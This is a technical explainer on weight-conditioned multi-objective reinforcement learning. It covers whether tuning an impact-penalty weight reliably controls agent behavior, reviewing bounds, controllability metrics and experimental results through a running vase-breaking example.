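*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) studies how much data is needed to cover every weight in finite problems where the reward functions are known and a simulator can return the result of any action in any state. With enough samples, one dataset gives, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best score at every weight, even if the operator chooses the weight after seeing the results. For two objectives, this takes about as much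 data as training for a single weight, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The guarantee also limits how much impact can rise when λ is increased. Wang's weights add up to 1, so a shortfall of ε becomes ε(1 + λ) in R − λC. If ε is 0.01, with task reward and impact rescaled to between 0 and 1 per step, the shortfalls at λ = 2 and λ = 3 are at most 0.03 and 0.04. Raising λ from 2 to 3 can therefore increase total impact by at most 0.07. But with γ = 0.99, this accuracy requires on the order of ten billion samples for every combination of state and action. Wang also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case.

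### One network instead of stored policies

A weight-conditioned network replaces the stored set of policies with a single approximation. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018) combines successor features with networks that take the task's weights as an input. Such a network predicts directly for the untried weight, so the formula no longer includes the distance to the nearest stored policy and reduces to 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the network's error at that weight.

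Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) derive limits of this kind for several methods in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. They also compare the sources of error in a grid world of 104 states, which is small enough to calculate each error exactly. Models that took the task as an input had markedly larger approximation errors than models fitted separately to each policy. But the separate models lost accuracy when no stored policy suited the new task, so total error was similar for all the methods.

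Di Ventura and colleagues note that conditioned models fit less well when the new reward is far from those in training. Sampling weights near the untried one may reduce ε but does not bound it. Nemecek and Parr leave open whether anyone can guarantee that these networks generalize well.

### What the limits leave out

Most of these results limit how much score the agent can lose, not how much its behavior can change. At λ = 1.025, an agent guaranteed to lose no more than 0.1 could still go either round the vase or through it. The results that limit impact directly still concern averages over many runs, and estimating those averages from a few runs adds another error. If a policy breaks the vase once in a hundred runs, a test of twenty runs has an 82 percent chance of showing no breakage.

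All of the limits take the penalty as given, so they do not protect against a penalty that measures the wrong thing, as in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example.

The limits also assume that the environment behaves as it did in training. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the result of Barreto and colleagues to environments that respond differently. The limit then grows with the difference between the environments and includes a further error that remains even when the stored forecasts are exact. This matters for an agent that learns about vases in a simulator and then works in a real house.

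A deep network's actions and forecasts come with no measure of their error. Nemecek and Parr assumed that forecast errors were small and left them out when deciding whether to train again. They suggest estimating the errors by running each policy at the weight where it was trained and comparing the results with its forecasts. An operator could check a weight-conditioned network's forecasts the same way at any weight that is safe to try. But a trial run can't measure how far the network falls short of the best policy, because it shows only what the network earned.

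## What experiments show at untried weights

The limits that an operator can calculate say little about a trained network, so its behavior at an untried weight is mostly a question for experiments. An untried weight can be a problem for the network in four ways:

- The weight may lie between weights that training sampled. If training drew weights from between 0.1 and 5, then 1.4 is almost certainly such a weight.
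- It may lie beyond the range that training sampled, as 7 does.
- It may lie inside that range, but in a part where training rarely went or had little useful data.
- Training may have sampled it often, but never in the state the agent is now in. For example, an operator might raise λ to 5 after an agent running at 0.5 has already broken the vase.

Most experiments test weights that lie between sampled ones. How convincing they are depends on how the researchers grade the results.

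### Grades that ignore the dial

Researchers usually grade weight-conditioned policies by hypervolume and expected utility. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that ignores its weight can score well on both.

To calculate hypervolume, researchers run the agent at many weights, keep the outcomes that no other outcome beats on every objective, and measure the area between them and a reference point that is at least as bad as all of them. With three objectives, the area becomes a volume. For the vase agent, if the reference point has a return of 0 and an impact of 6, going round covers a 6-by-5 rectangle, an area of 30. Going through adds a 4-by-1 strip, for a total of 34. Staying put adds nothing because its return is no better than the reference point's.

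Expected utility is an average score over many weights. In its usual form, the score at each weight is based on the best outcome the agent reached at any weight, even if the agent reached that outcome only at a different weight.

The table gives grades for three vase agents at λ = 0.5, 3 and 8. The agent with the reversed dial stays put at 0.5, goes around the vase at 3 and goes through it at 8.

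| Agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Average score earned | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best plan | 34 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Always goes round | 30 | 2.2 | 2.2 | undefined |
| Has a reversed dial | 34 | 3.5 | −9 | −1 |

An agent that responds to the penalty weight in reverse loses no score on hypervolume or expected utility, because neither metric records which weight produced which outcome. Averaging the scores the agent actually earned when given each weight reveals the reversal. But that average depends on both the agent's general skill and its response to the weight, so a skilled agent that ignores its weight can outscore a less skilled one that responds to it.

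De las Heras Molins and colleagues therefore measure controllability, the degree to which changing the weight changes behavior in the intended direction. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the weights with the order of the results. It is 1 if they match, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the correlation between λ and how low the impact is. It is undefined for an agent whose results never change.

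### Thirty weights in three games

To test these measures, de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained agents to play Tetris, Snake and a simplified MOBA (a battle game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base). Each game had three objectives. One kind of agent received the weights as an input, another had the same multi-objective training but never saw the weights, and a third was an ordinary PPO agent trained on a single reward. The researchers trained each kind from 30 random seeds, selected the best runs by game performance and return, and tested them at 30 evenly spaced sets of weights.

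| Game | Hypervolume with weight input | Same method without it | Ordinary PPO | Rank correlation for each objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.13 | clearing lines together 0.87, dropping pieces fast 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |
| Snake | 1.02 | 0.31 | 1.17 | avoiding collisions 0.96, eating food −0.16, eating dead snakes −0.66 |
| MOBA | 0.37 | 0.34 | 1.33 | gaining experience 0.74, avoiding death 0.52, destroying towers 0.06 |

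Ordinary PPO, which isn't conditioned on the penalty weight, had the largest hypervolume in Snake and in the MOBA. In the MOBA, its hypervolume was more than three times the conditioned agent's because it played better. Expected utility differed little between the agents. In Snake, it was 1.99 for ordinary PPO and 1.97 for the conditioned agent.

The correlations show that one network can respond as intended to some of its weights and not others. In Tetris, all three weights worked. In the MOBA, the weight on destroying towers had almost no effect on how much reward the agent earned from destroying them. In Snake, agents given a higher weight on eating dead snakes ate fewer of them.

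De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the design of the Snake rewards. Eating part of a dead snake earns 0.01, food earns 0.1, and a collision costs 1, so even a large weight on dead snakes gives the agent little reason to pursue them. An impact penalty in badly chosen units could likewise have little effect even at a large weight.

A perfect agent in a single-player game could not produce such a strong reversal. The argument that impact never rises with λ also shows that an objective's return never falls when its weight rises and the other weights keep their ratio. Snake is harder to interpret because 256 snakes share each game, so the supply of dead snakes depends on how the other snakes play.

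Of the nine objectives, the penalties for colliding and dying are the most similar to an impact penalty, since the agent avoids them by being careful. Their correlations were 0.96 and 0.52, so even for this kind of objective, adjusting the weight may not reliably control the agent's behavior.

### A correct order with a weak response

Each training episode in these games used new, randomly drawn weights, so nearly every test weight fell between sampled ones. Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind in *PROMO*, training a four-legged robot to balance following commands, staying stable and saving energy. In simulation, they ran 1,024 copies of the robot at each of 100 random settings of the weights. The average rank correlation was 0.84. Over four settings it was 0.66, so the figure depends heavily on which weights are tested.

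The simulated robots fell in 7.5 percent of runs on average, mostly at settings near the extremes. Training drew its weights from a truncated range, so some of those settings may have been outside it. On a real robot, Mousa and colleagues compared a balanced setting with three that each favored one objective. Each of the three improved the result it targeted at all three speeds tested. Energy use fell by 11 to 30 percent, position error by 24 to 39 percent and the largest tilt of the body by 9 to 59 percent.

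A rank correlation contains no information about the size of such changes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, measured size and order separately on simulated humanoids that could walk in five styles, such as swinging their arms more or moving more smoothly. They raised one style's weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 settings and recorded three things:

- The response is how much that style's reward changed per unit of weight.
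- Leakage is how much the rewards for the other styles changed.
- Rank accuracy is the share of pairs of settings in which the higher weight earned the higher reward. Guessing would give about 0.5.

The researchers wanted to know where in PPO training to combine the objectives. The program can add up the rewards before they reach the critic, or keep them separate and combine the advantages, as in the two-channel loop. It can also clip each objective separately and combine the losses, or compute a gradient for each objective and remove the parts that conflict.

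| Where the objectives combine | Response | Leakage | Rank accuracy | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Advantages | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Clipped losses | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Gradients | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Combining the rewards early made adjusting the weights about twice as effective, but more of that effect was on styles the operator hadn't asked to change. With an impact penalty, some spillover is intended, because reducing impact normally reduces task return.

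For arm swing, combining gradients gave a higher rank accuracy than combining rewards (0.97 versus 0.90) but only about a third of the response (0.24 versus 0.70). A researcher who compared only rank accuracy would therefore choose the method with the smaller effect.

Smoothness, which penalizes abrupt changes in action, was the style most like an impact penalty. When the program combined advantages, the response was 0.009 and the rank accuracy was 0.53, so changing the weight had almost no effect on behavior. When it combined rewards, the response was 0.17 and the rank accuracy was 0.89. Combining advantages does not always weaken the response, however. In a second humanoid simulator, every method that Huang and colleagues compared had an average response close to 0.5 and a rank accuracy above 0.92.

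The response also doesn't measure how evenly an agent's behavior changes across the settings. Because the settings are evenly spaced, the average of the slopes between neighboring settings equals the total change divided by the total range. An agent that changes all at once between two settings therefore gets the same response as one that changes by the same total amount in small steps.

### Conditioned policies against specialists

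A network that covers every weight might do worse at each one than a specialist, an agent trained for that weight alone. AMOR's fixed-weight policy beat its conditioned one at equal weights. Mousa and colleagues got more mixed results when they compared their robot's conditioned policy with specialists for single objectives. The conditioned policy scored higher on following commands (20.1 against 17.8) and on saving energy (−2.2 against −2.9), but lower on stability (−2.2 against −1.9). The robot also fell less often with the conditioned policy, in 8.4 percent of runs against 12.6 percent. They suggest that training with varied weights may have given the shared network a broader range of behavior.

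*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) compares a conditioned humanoid controller with one trained for just as long at a single fixed set of weights. The conditioned controller still learned, but the rewards in the two curves are weighted differently, so the curves can't show which controller was better.

The most detailed comparison is between traffic-light controllers. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, Adam and Schmidtner (2026) trained a controller to give buses priority without holding up everyone else. The task is to reduce bus delay, and delay to traffic as a whole corresponds to impact. This resembles an impact penalty more than most robot tasks do, because the harm falls on bystanders. The researchers also trained 11 specialists, each for a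 different weight. The table converts three of those weights to λ and gives the average delay in seconds at two simulated intersections.

| Intersection | λ | Buses, conditioned | Other traffic, conditioned | Buses, specialist | Other traffic, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| New York | 1 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 13.4 | 17.4 |
| New York | 0.43 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
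| Chicago | 2.3 | 36.4 | 57.4 | 47.8 | 52.1 |
| Chicago | 1 | 30.7 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 54.4 |
| Chicago | 0.43 | 32.9 | 65.3 | 43.9 | 63.6 |

In New York, as λ fell, the conditioned policy sped up buses and slowed other traffic slightly, as an operator would hope. The specialists were more erratic, and the one for λ = 1 delayed other traffic far more than those for the next lower and next higher λ. In the tests of LION, separately trained policies were also more erratic than the conditioned one.

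In Chicago, lowering λ from 1 to 0.43 in the conditioned policy raised the average delay by 7 seconds for other traffic and by 2 seconds for buses, though the change for buses is well within the variation between runs. The increase was larger among the most delayed tenth of other vehicles, where the mean delay rose by 24 seconds, from 174 to 198.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, because the conditioned policy used the envelope update and the specialists used PPO. The program also barred the specialists from requesting signal changes that broke the timing rules, but only penalized the conditioned policy for requesting them. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps, so the 11 specialists together had 11 times as much training as the conditioned policy.

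How well the dial worked also varied by intersection. At most of the 13 intersections, the conditioned policy beat a fixed timetable on both kinds of delay at more than half the weights. At another Chicago intersection, where Adam and Schmidtner had tuned their training settings, it did so at an average of 1 weight in 11. They recommend keeping the dial at moderate settings, monitoring the delay to other traffic, and turning the dial back if that delay exceeds a threshold. An operator could treat λ the same way if the impact shows up quickly enough and can be undone.

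### Weights that training neglects

A network may not learn about every weight even if training samples them all. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) found that hindsight relabeling can narrow the set of weights the network learns from when it replaces the weights the agent was given with weights based on what the agent achieved.

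Suppose a hopping robot is told to trade speed against energy but falls over after a few dozen steps. The short shuffle before the fall is weak evidence of the trade-off it was given, but relabeling trains the critic as if the operator had wanted that shuffle. After many such episodes, the critic has been trained on a small cluster of weights, and nothing corrects its predictions at other weights. Bonin and colleagues call this preference coverage collapse.

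The experiments covered four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, with 16 random seeds for most of the 36 combinations. Expected utility was calculated from the score the agent earned at each weight, which differs from the usual form. Relabeling clearly lowered expected utility in 19 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, raised it in one, and made no clear difference in the other 16.

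Bonin and colleagues counted a weight as abandoned if the agent's outcomes were worth less than 90 percent of what the same algorithm achieved at that weight without relabeling. In the 19 combinations that relabeling harmed, an average of 69 percent of the weights counted as abandoned. In most of the cases they examined closely, performance held up near the trade-off the agent had achieved and fell steeply farther from it.

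Performance collapsed suddenly as the share of relabeled steps increased. On one hopping task, relabeling half of the steps did not hurt performance, but relabeling three-quarters lowered it by about half a standard deviation, and relabeling all of them lowered it by 3.5. Training error did not reveal the collapse. In 34 of the 36 combinations, the critic's error was smaller on the relabeled weights than on the original ones, because a narrow set of weights is easier to fit.

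Bonin and colleagues' remedy moves each weight only a quarter of the way from the one the agent was given toward the one it achieved. This cut the abandoned share from 69 percent to 6 percent and restored the score in 16 of the 19 combinations that relabeling alone had harmed. It lowered the score in one combination that relabeling alone had not harmed.

The standard relabeling formula gives no weight to objectives that are always costs, which caused part of the damage when that formula was used. The formula of Shianifar and colleagues would neglect an impact penalty in much the same way. Bonin and colleagues used a corrected formula for their main results, so this error does not explain the 19 harmed combinations.

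These findings seem to conflict with those of Shianifar and colleagues, whose relabeling raised a humanoid's average score fivefold. Bonin and colleagues used the same underlying algorithm and found no clear effect on a humanoid. The difference may be because Shianifar and colleagues also drew some new weights close to the original ones, which would keep the critic's training spread out. Neither study tested that explanation.

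According to *Which Preferences to Train On?*, earlier work found that language models given the weights in their prompt are also sensitive to how those weights are distributed in training, and become easier to steer as the distribution narrows. Training on a narrower range of weights may therefore give better control within that range.

### Weights missing from the data

Published tests rarely give agents that learn by acting a weight outside their trained range, because designers usually sample the whole simplex during training. The simplex covers every λ from zero to infinity, so even extreme weights are within the range, though rarely sampled. The closest evidence on how an agent trained on weights from 0.1 to 5 would behave outside that range comes from offline learning, where researchers can delete some weights from the data. Researchers have also taken agents that receive an impact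 budget as input and tested them with budgets they had not seen.

*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023) provides a standard dataset of recorded runs by simulated robots under many different weights. In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made two incomplete versions of this dataset, one with gaps inside the range of weights and one missing both ends of the range. They tested agents at the missing weights and measured the return deviation, which is the gap between the outcomes the agents reached and a prediction of the best possible outcomes.

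The table shows their results for a walking robot. MORvS is a conditioned network that imitates recorded runs with suitable weights and returns. MODULI plans the robot's movements with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators.

| Method | Missing weights | Hypervolume (millions) | Return deviation (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORvS | none | 5.14 | not applicable |
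| MORvS | gaps inside the range | 5.14 | 0.65 |
| MORvS | both ends | 4.85 | 1.45 |
| MODULI | none | 5.20 | not applicable |
| MODULI | gaps inside the range | 5.20 | 0.15 |
| MODULI | both ends | 5.10 | 0.28 |

Deleting weights inside the range did not change the hypervolume of either MORvS or MODULI, although MORvS did four times worse than MODULI at the deleted weights. Hypervolume can stay high because outcomes from the remaining weights cover nearly the same area.

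On all six robot tasks, both methods had a larger return deviation when the missing weights were at the ends of the range than when they were inside it. For MODULI, the deviation was usually about twice as large at the ends, and on one hopping robot it was 11 times as large. These ratios are rough because the two tests delete different weights, but the consistent direction gives an operator more reason to trust a weight between those used in training than one beyond them.

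The agents also failed in different ways. A network that only imitated recorded actions earned very low returns at weights missing from its training data. MODULI's basic planner tended to produce the behavior for the nearest weight in its training data. For an impact penalty, that would be a fairly safe failure, because an agent given a weight above its training range would still act as cautiously as it had learned to.

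Yuan and colleagues trained a second network to learn how behavior changes with the weight and to extrapolate that change beyond the data. This helped on most tasks, but it assumes that behavior keeps changing in the same way outside the data. The vase agent goes round at every λ from 1 to 6. If its data covered only that range, the second network would learn that the weight makes no difference and would predict going round at 0.5 and 8 as well. The best plan is to go through at 0.5 and to stay put at 8.

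*Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent trained on recordings from policies that all had the same fixed preference. Each reward was recorded separately, so the agent could learn which recorded actions would suit other preferences. It was tested at 101 evenly spaced settings, and on a simulated cheetah its hypervolume was up to 2.7 times that of the recordings. But before each test, the agent used 30 live runs at that setting to adjust how closely it imitated the recordings, so the settings were no longer untried when it was tested.

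Lin and colleagues also found that offline training can erase differences between weights. When they trained one policy for each of two opposing objectives on the full set of mixed recordings, the two policies earned very similar returns because both imitated the same mixture of behavior. Removing recordings made under preferences very different from each policy's objective made the policies differ again.

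### Changing the weight during a run

Nearly all of these tests keep the penalty weight λ fixed throughout a run. But an operator is likely to change it partway through, most likely by raising it after seeing the agent do something alarming.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tried one such change in Tetris. For the first 500 steps, the agent had equal weights on dropping pieces fast and clearing multiple lines at once, and none on rotating pieces. The researchers then moved all of the weight to rotation, and the agent began to rotate its pieces much more often. The rewards changed after a short delay, which the researchers attribute to the network's memory of earlier steps. Even a short delay could matter to an operator trying to stop an agent just before it reaches a vase.

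This was a single episode, about a minute long, that the researchers chose as an illustration. Other systems have also coped with changes during a run. The humanoid in *PCHC* stayed stable in simulation when its weights switched from one extreme to the other, and AMOR's robot changed its weights during a pirouette. But none of these tests puts a cautious agent into a situation that a bold one has created. In Tetris, for example, the board looks much the same whether or not the player likes rotating pieces.

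If each training episode uses one penalty weight throughout, an agent at λ = 5 always starts in an untouched room and seldom disorders it. It therefore has little or no experience of acting cautiously in a room that is already disordered, with broken glass on the floor and a table dragged halfway across it. Training included disordered rooms at low weights, but may never have combined them with λ = 5.

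Designers could fill this gap by changing λ partway through some training episodes. Methods that relabel stored steps might need fewer of these changes than PPO does, because they can reuse steps from low-weight runs to train at high weights. A simple test in a simulator would be to run the agent at a low weight until it has done some damage, raise the weight, and compare its further impact with that of an agent trained to be cautious from the same state.

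### What a rank correlation near 1 establishes

When λ weights an impact penalty, a rank correlation near 1 between λ and low impact shows that raising λ usually lowered measured impact at the tested weights. This rules out the possibility that λ has no effect or the reverse of the intended one, which hypervolume can't do. It doesn't show that any setting of λ makes the agent cautious enough.

Suppose an agent breaks the vase at every weight but bumps the chair a little less as λ rises. If its impacts at five weights are 5.4, 5.3, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0, its correlation is exactly 1. A perfect vase agent tested at λ = 0.5, 2, 3, 5 and 8 has impacts of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Its correlation is only 0.89 because it correctly uses the same plan at three of the weights.

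A high correlation can also hide a dangerous exception. In a sweep over 30 weights, for example, impact could fall at every step except at the twentieth weight, where the agent does more damage than at any other. The correlation would still be 0.92. An operator who saw only that number would have no reason to avoid the twentieth weight, but a plot of impact against λ would show the problem.

The correlation also doesn't reveal a sudden change in the right direction. If impact falls slightly at 28 of the 29 steps between those weights and from 5 to 1 at the other step, the correlation is exactly 1, as it would be for a steady decline.

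## Whether conditioning smooths abrupt transitions or hides them

A weight-conditioned policy often changes more gradually with the penalty weight λ than agents trained separately at each weight. Some of this smoothness is a real improvement, because separately trained agents also differ by chance. But where the best policy changes abruptly, a network can change gradually only by following a worse policy at some weights or by choosing at random between two good ones. Which of these happens depends on how the network turns its outputs into actions.

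### Two sources of abruptness

Suppose an operator trains one agent at λ = 2 and another at λ = 2.1, and the two behave quite differently. There may be a breakpoint between the two weights. But training starts from random parameters and explores at random, so two runs can behave differently even at the same weight. If the routes to the left and right of the vase score equally well, one run may settle on the left and the other on the right. Or one run may find the detour while the other never does and learns to stay put.

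Joint training can legitimately remove differences of this second kind. What the network learns at λ = 2 largely carries over to λ = 2.1, so if it goes left at one weight, it will probably go left at the other. This loses nothing because the two routes tie. If the network finds the detour at one weight, it can also use that detour at the other.

A true breakpoint is a property of the task, so repeating the training does not move it. The vase agent's best plan, for example, changes from going through to going round at λ = 1 in every repetition. Designers can therefore repeat the training to tell whether an abrupt change comes from the task or from chance. If several agents trained at λ = 2 differ from one another as much as they differ from agents trained at λ = 2.1, the difference between the two settings is probably due to chance.

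A conditioned network comes from a single training run. Joint training makes its settings consistent with one another, but a second run might produce an agent that goes right at every penalty weight, or one that changes plans at a different weight. To find out whether a smooth curve will reappear, designers have to train the network again.

### Steering between two safe routes

Now suppose the vase agent is a robot that can set its steering to any number from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and a vase stands directly ahead. The figures are invented for this example.

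| Steering | Result | R | C | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Passes on the left and nudges a chair | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | Passes on the right and brushes a curtain | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | Hits the vase | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The best plan is to pass the vase on the right when λ is below 1 and on the left when λ is above 1, and neither plan breaks it. But if a network's steering varies continuously with λ, it must pass through 0 on the way from 1 (right) to −1 (left). If the steering falls linearly from 1 at λ = 0.9 to −1 at λ = 1.1, and the robot hits the vase whenever its steering is between −0.3 and 0.3, it will hit the vase at every weight between 0.97 and 1.03. Well-trained specialists would miss the vase at all of those weights.

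More training could make the line steeper and the dangerous range narrower, but the range can't disappear while the steering stays continuous. Training also provides little incentive to narrow it. When the impact weight w = λ/(1 + λ) is sampled uniformly between 0 and 1, these values of λ come up in about 1.5 percent of episodes, so losing 3 points in each lowers the average score by less than 0.05.

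A real robot can correct its course on the way, so its first steering command doesn't determine where it ends up. But if its steering varies continuously with the weight, and its motion with its steering, then its sideways position as it draws level with the vase also varies continuously with the weight. The robot passes to the right of the vase at low weights and to the left at high ones, so at some weight in between it hits the vase. It can avoid the collision only by stopping short or by passing on the same side at every weight. Always passing on the left is safe, but at λ = 0.5 it scores 5.5, while passing on the right would score 6.

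Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem for a vehicle's starting position. A car should pass an obstacle on the side where it starts. They proved that a continuous policy can't match the best paths if those paths go round both sides of an obstacle. If the possible starting positions surround the obstacle and every path must end in the same goal region, a car following a continuous policy will hit the obstacle from at least one of those positions. Their theorems are about the state, not a penalty weight, but a conditioned network takes λ as one more input, and the argument about the robot's sideways position is the same.

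In simulation, continuous policies steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side, but drove straight on near the center. A real mobile robot moving at 0.3 meters per second avoided a box when starting from either side but hit it when starting from the middle.

Their remedy is a network that proposes several candidate actions, each with a probability, and takes the most probable one. As the starting position crosses the middle of the road, a different candidate becomes the most probable and the steering jumps from one side to the other. This jump avoids the collision that a smooth change in steering causes. The robot with the vase needs the same kind of jump at λ = 1.

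### Greedy choice moves the jump

Agents that use Q-learning can't blend two actions, so the jump remains. Errors in the estimated scores move it to a different weight.

For the vase agent with four plans, going through scores 4 − 4λ more than going round. This gap is zero at λ = 1. If the network overestimates the gap by 0.8, it switches where 4 − 4λ + 0.8 = 0, which is at λ = 1.2. In general, the jump moves by roughly

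$$\frac{\text{error in the score gap}}{\text{difference in impact}} = \frac{0.8}{4} = 0.2$$

At λ = 1.1, this agent still breaks the vase, although the best agent would go around it. The mistake lowers its score by only 0.4, so training does little to correct it.

The same error of 0.8 can move the breakpoint between going round and staying put much further, from 6 to anywhere between 5.2 and 6.8, because those plans differ in measured impact by only 1. An error of a given size therefore moves a breakpoint less when the two plans differ more in measured impact.

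The error can vary with λ. If it never exceeds 0.8 in either direction, the agent switches between going through and going round only at weights between 0.8 and 1.2, but it may switch more than once. For example, it might go round at 0.9, through at 1.1 and round again at 1.15. Sharing parameters makes such reversals less likely, because errors at neighboring weights tend to be similar, but it doesn't rule them out.

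### Random choice hides the jump in an average

Many conditioned policies, including the PPO agents of de las Heras Molins and colleagues, assign a probability to each action and then sample an action from those probabilities. The probabilities can change smoothly with λ even where the best action changes abruptly.

Entropy regularization produces this kind of policy. It adds a bonus to the reward for spreading probability over several actions, and a number α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the vase agent makes a single choice between going through and going round. The best policy under the bonus goes through with probability

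$$P(\text{through}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4 - 4\lambda)/\alpha}}$$

At a temperature of 0.4, this gives the following results.

| λ | Probability of going through | Average impact | Impact of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 90% | 4.6 | 1 or 5 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 3.9 | 1 or 5 |
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 1 or 5 |
| 1.1 | 27% | 2.1 | 1 or 5 |
| 1.22 | 10% | 1.4 | 1 or 5 |

In every run the agent either breaks the vase or leaves it standing, and raising λ changes only the odds, so a plot of average impact would show a gentle slope. At λ = 1.22, an agent that meets ten such vases in turn has a 65 percent chance of breaking at least one.

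The width of this slope, measured from 90 to 10 percent, is about 4.4α divided by the difference in impact. A temperature of 0.04 would confine it to weights between 0.978 and 1.022. A plan that did ten times as much extra damage would have the same effect, so the most harmful transitions are also the steepest.

Xu proved in *The Policy Cliff* that entropy regularization makes the best policy continuous. If no step's reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any set of actions in a given state changes by at most

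$$\frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

where γ is the discount factor. Moving λ by 0.01 changes the reward for a step by at most 0.05 if the largest impact in one step is 5. For a single choice, where γ is 0, the limit at α = 0.4 is about 6 percentage points, and the largest change the vase agent actually makes is 2.5 points. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 625 percentage points, which rules nothing out. The theorem then constrains the policy only for changes in λ below 0.0016.

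The drawback of this continuity is that the agent sometimes takes an action it has correctly estimated to be worse. Xu describes the effect as blurring, with less decisive behavior and some loss of reward. With an impact penalty, an agent on the cautious side of a breakpoint still does the damage occasionally.

The form of the score determines how fast that chance shrinks as λ rises. With R − λC, raising λ widens the gap between the two routes' scores without limit, so the chance of going through falls toward zero. With (1 − w)R − wC, whose weights add up to 1, the gap never exceeds 4, so at a fixed temperature of 1 the agent would break the vase in about 1.8 percent of runs even at the highest w. To prevent this, designers could lower the temperature as w rises.

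*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a smoother formula and proves that the best returns then change continuously with the weights. Those returns are expected values, so individual runs could still differ sharply.

Choosing actions at random doesn't solve the problem for the robot that steers. PPO policies for continuous actions usually sample from a bell curve around one central value. If that value moves continuously from right to left as λ changes, the curve is centered on the vase at λ = 1. A distribution with two peaks could avoid this. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses flow matching, a way to sample from complicated distributions, and reports better interpolation and extrapolation than earlier methods on robot tasks. Such a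 policy can keep the left and right routes separate, but it still chooses between them by chance at weights where both have a substantial probability.

An operator can also turn off the randomness so that the agent always takes its most probable action. The vase agent's behavior then changes abruptly at λ = 1 again. Someone who tests the random version but deploys the deterministic one is deploying a different policy from the one they tested.

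### When states switch at different weights

The examples so far involve a single choice, but a policy makes many in a row. A network that is slightly wrong in one state can combine part of a bold plan with part of a cautious one.

Suppose the hallway forks into a short corridor that leads to the vase and a detour. If the agent walks up to the vase and turns back, the lost time reduces the detour's return from 6 to 5.8. At the vase, continuing scores 10 − 5λ and turning back scores 5.8 − λ, so the best agent turns back when λ is above 1.05. At the fork, the best agent takes the detour when λ is above 1, but this network overestimates the short corridor's score by 0.4, so it takes the detour only when λ is above 1.1.

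At λ = 1.08 the agent therefore walks back and forth between the fork and the vase until time runs out, never reaching its goal. Its return and score are both 0, although the best plan scores 4.92. Both a bold agent and a cautious one would have reached the goal, though the cautious one would have taken longer. If each turn in the narrow corridor also scraped the wall slightly, the damage would add up and could eventually exceed that of breaking the vase.

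More training at this weight would teach the critic that the short corridor leads nowhere. But uniform sampling of w picks a weight between 1.05 and 1.1 in only about 1.2 percent of episodes, so the agent may not get enough practice there. The problem would not show up in agents trained separately at 0.9 and 1.2, since each would follow one plan from start to finish.

### Why LION's curves are smooth

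LION seems to be good evidence that conditioning produces smooth transitions. Its policy is a deterministic network with continuous outputs, like the steering robot's, but Swazinna and colleagues found smooth curves on most of their logs and no trouble with interpolation.

LION's squared-distance penalty probably explains much of this, because each equal step away from the old controller adds more penalty than the last. If reward rises in proportion to the departure, the best departure changes gradually with λ, as the best speed did for the robot on the dusty floor, and there is no jump for conditioning to smooth or hide. The agent has no such gradual range of options when a vase breaks all at once.

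Swazinna and colleagues also tested LION in a simple two-dimensional world where the task is closer to choosing between plans. The old controller moved toward whichever of two points was nearer to the start. The new policy's reward was highest near a third point, closer to the lower-left target. As the operator gave the policy more freedom, it moved toward the upper-right target from fewer places and toward the lower-left one from more. The places where it changed direction must have switched at different settings, so the overall map can change gradually even when the behavior at a given place changes a great deal. Heading somewhere between the two targets loses only a little reward on an open plane, but the same compromise in a hallway might make the agent hit the vase.

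The researchers don't assume the curves will always be smooth. Besides their caveat about very different behaviors, they write that joint training forces the settings to interpolate smoothly, "although this must not always be the case".

One of their results does show interpolation distorting behavior. Under uniform sampling, behavior at the two extremes became more alike even in the two-dimensional world, where the network had ample capacity. With an impact penalty, this kind of distortion could make the most cautious setting less cautious than the designers intended, while every curve stayed smooth.

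### Separate families of policies

In *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020) found that robots that trade speed against energy need more than one way of moving, rather than a single one that they speed up or slow down. They trained a population of separate policies, starting with random networks that were each trained at a different weight, then repeatedly choosing which policy to train further and at which weight. They then looked for groups among the parameters of the best policies.

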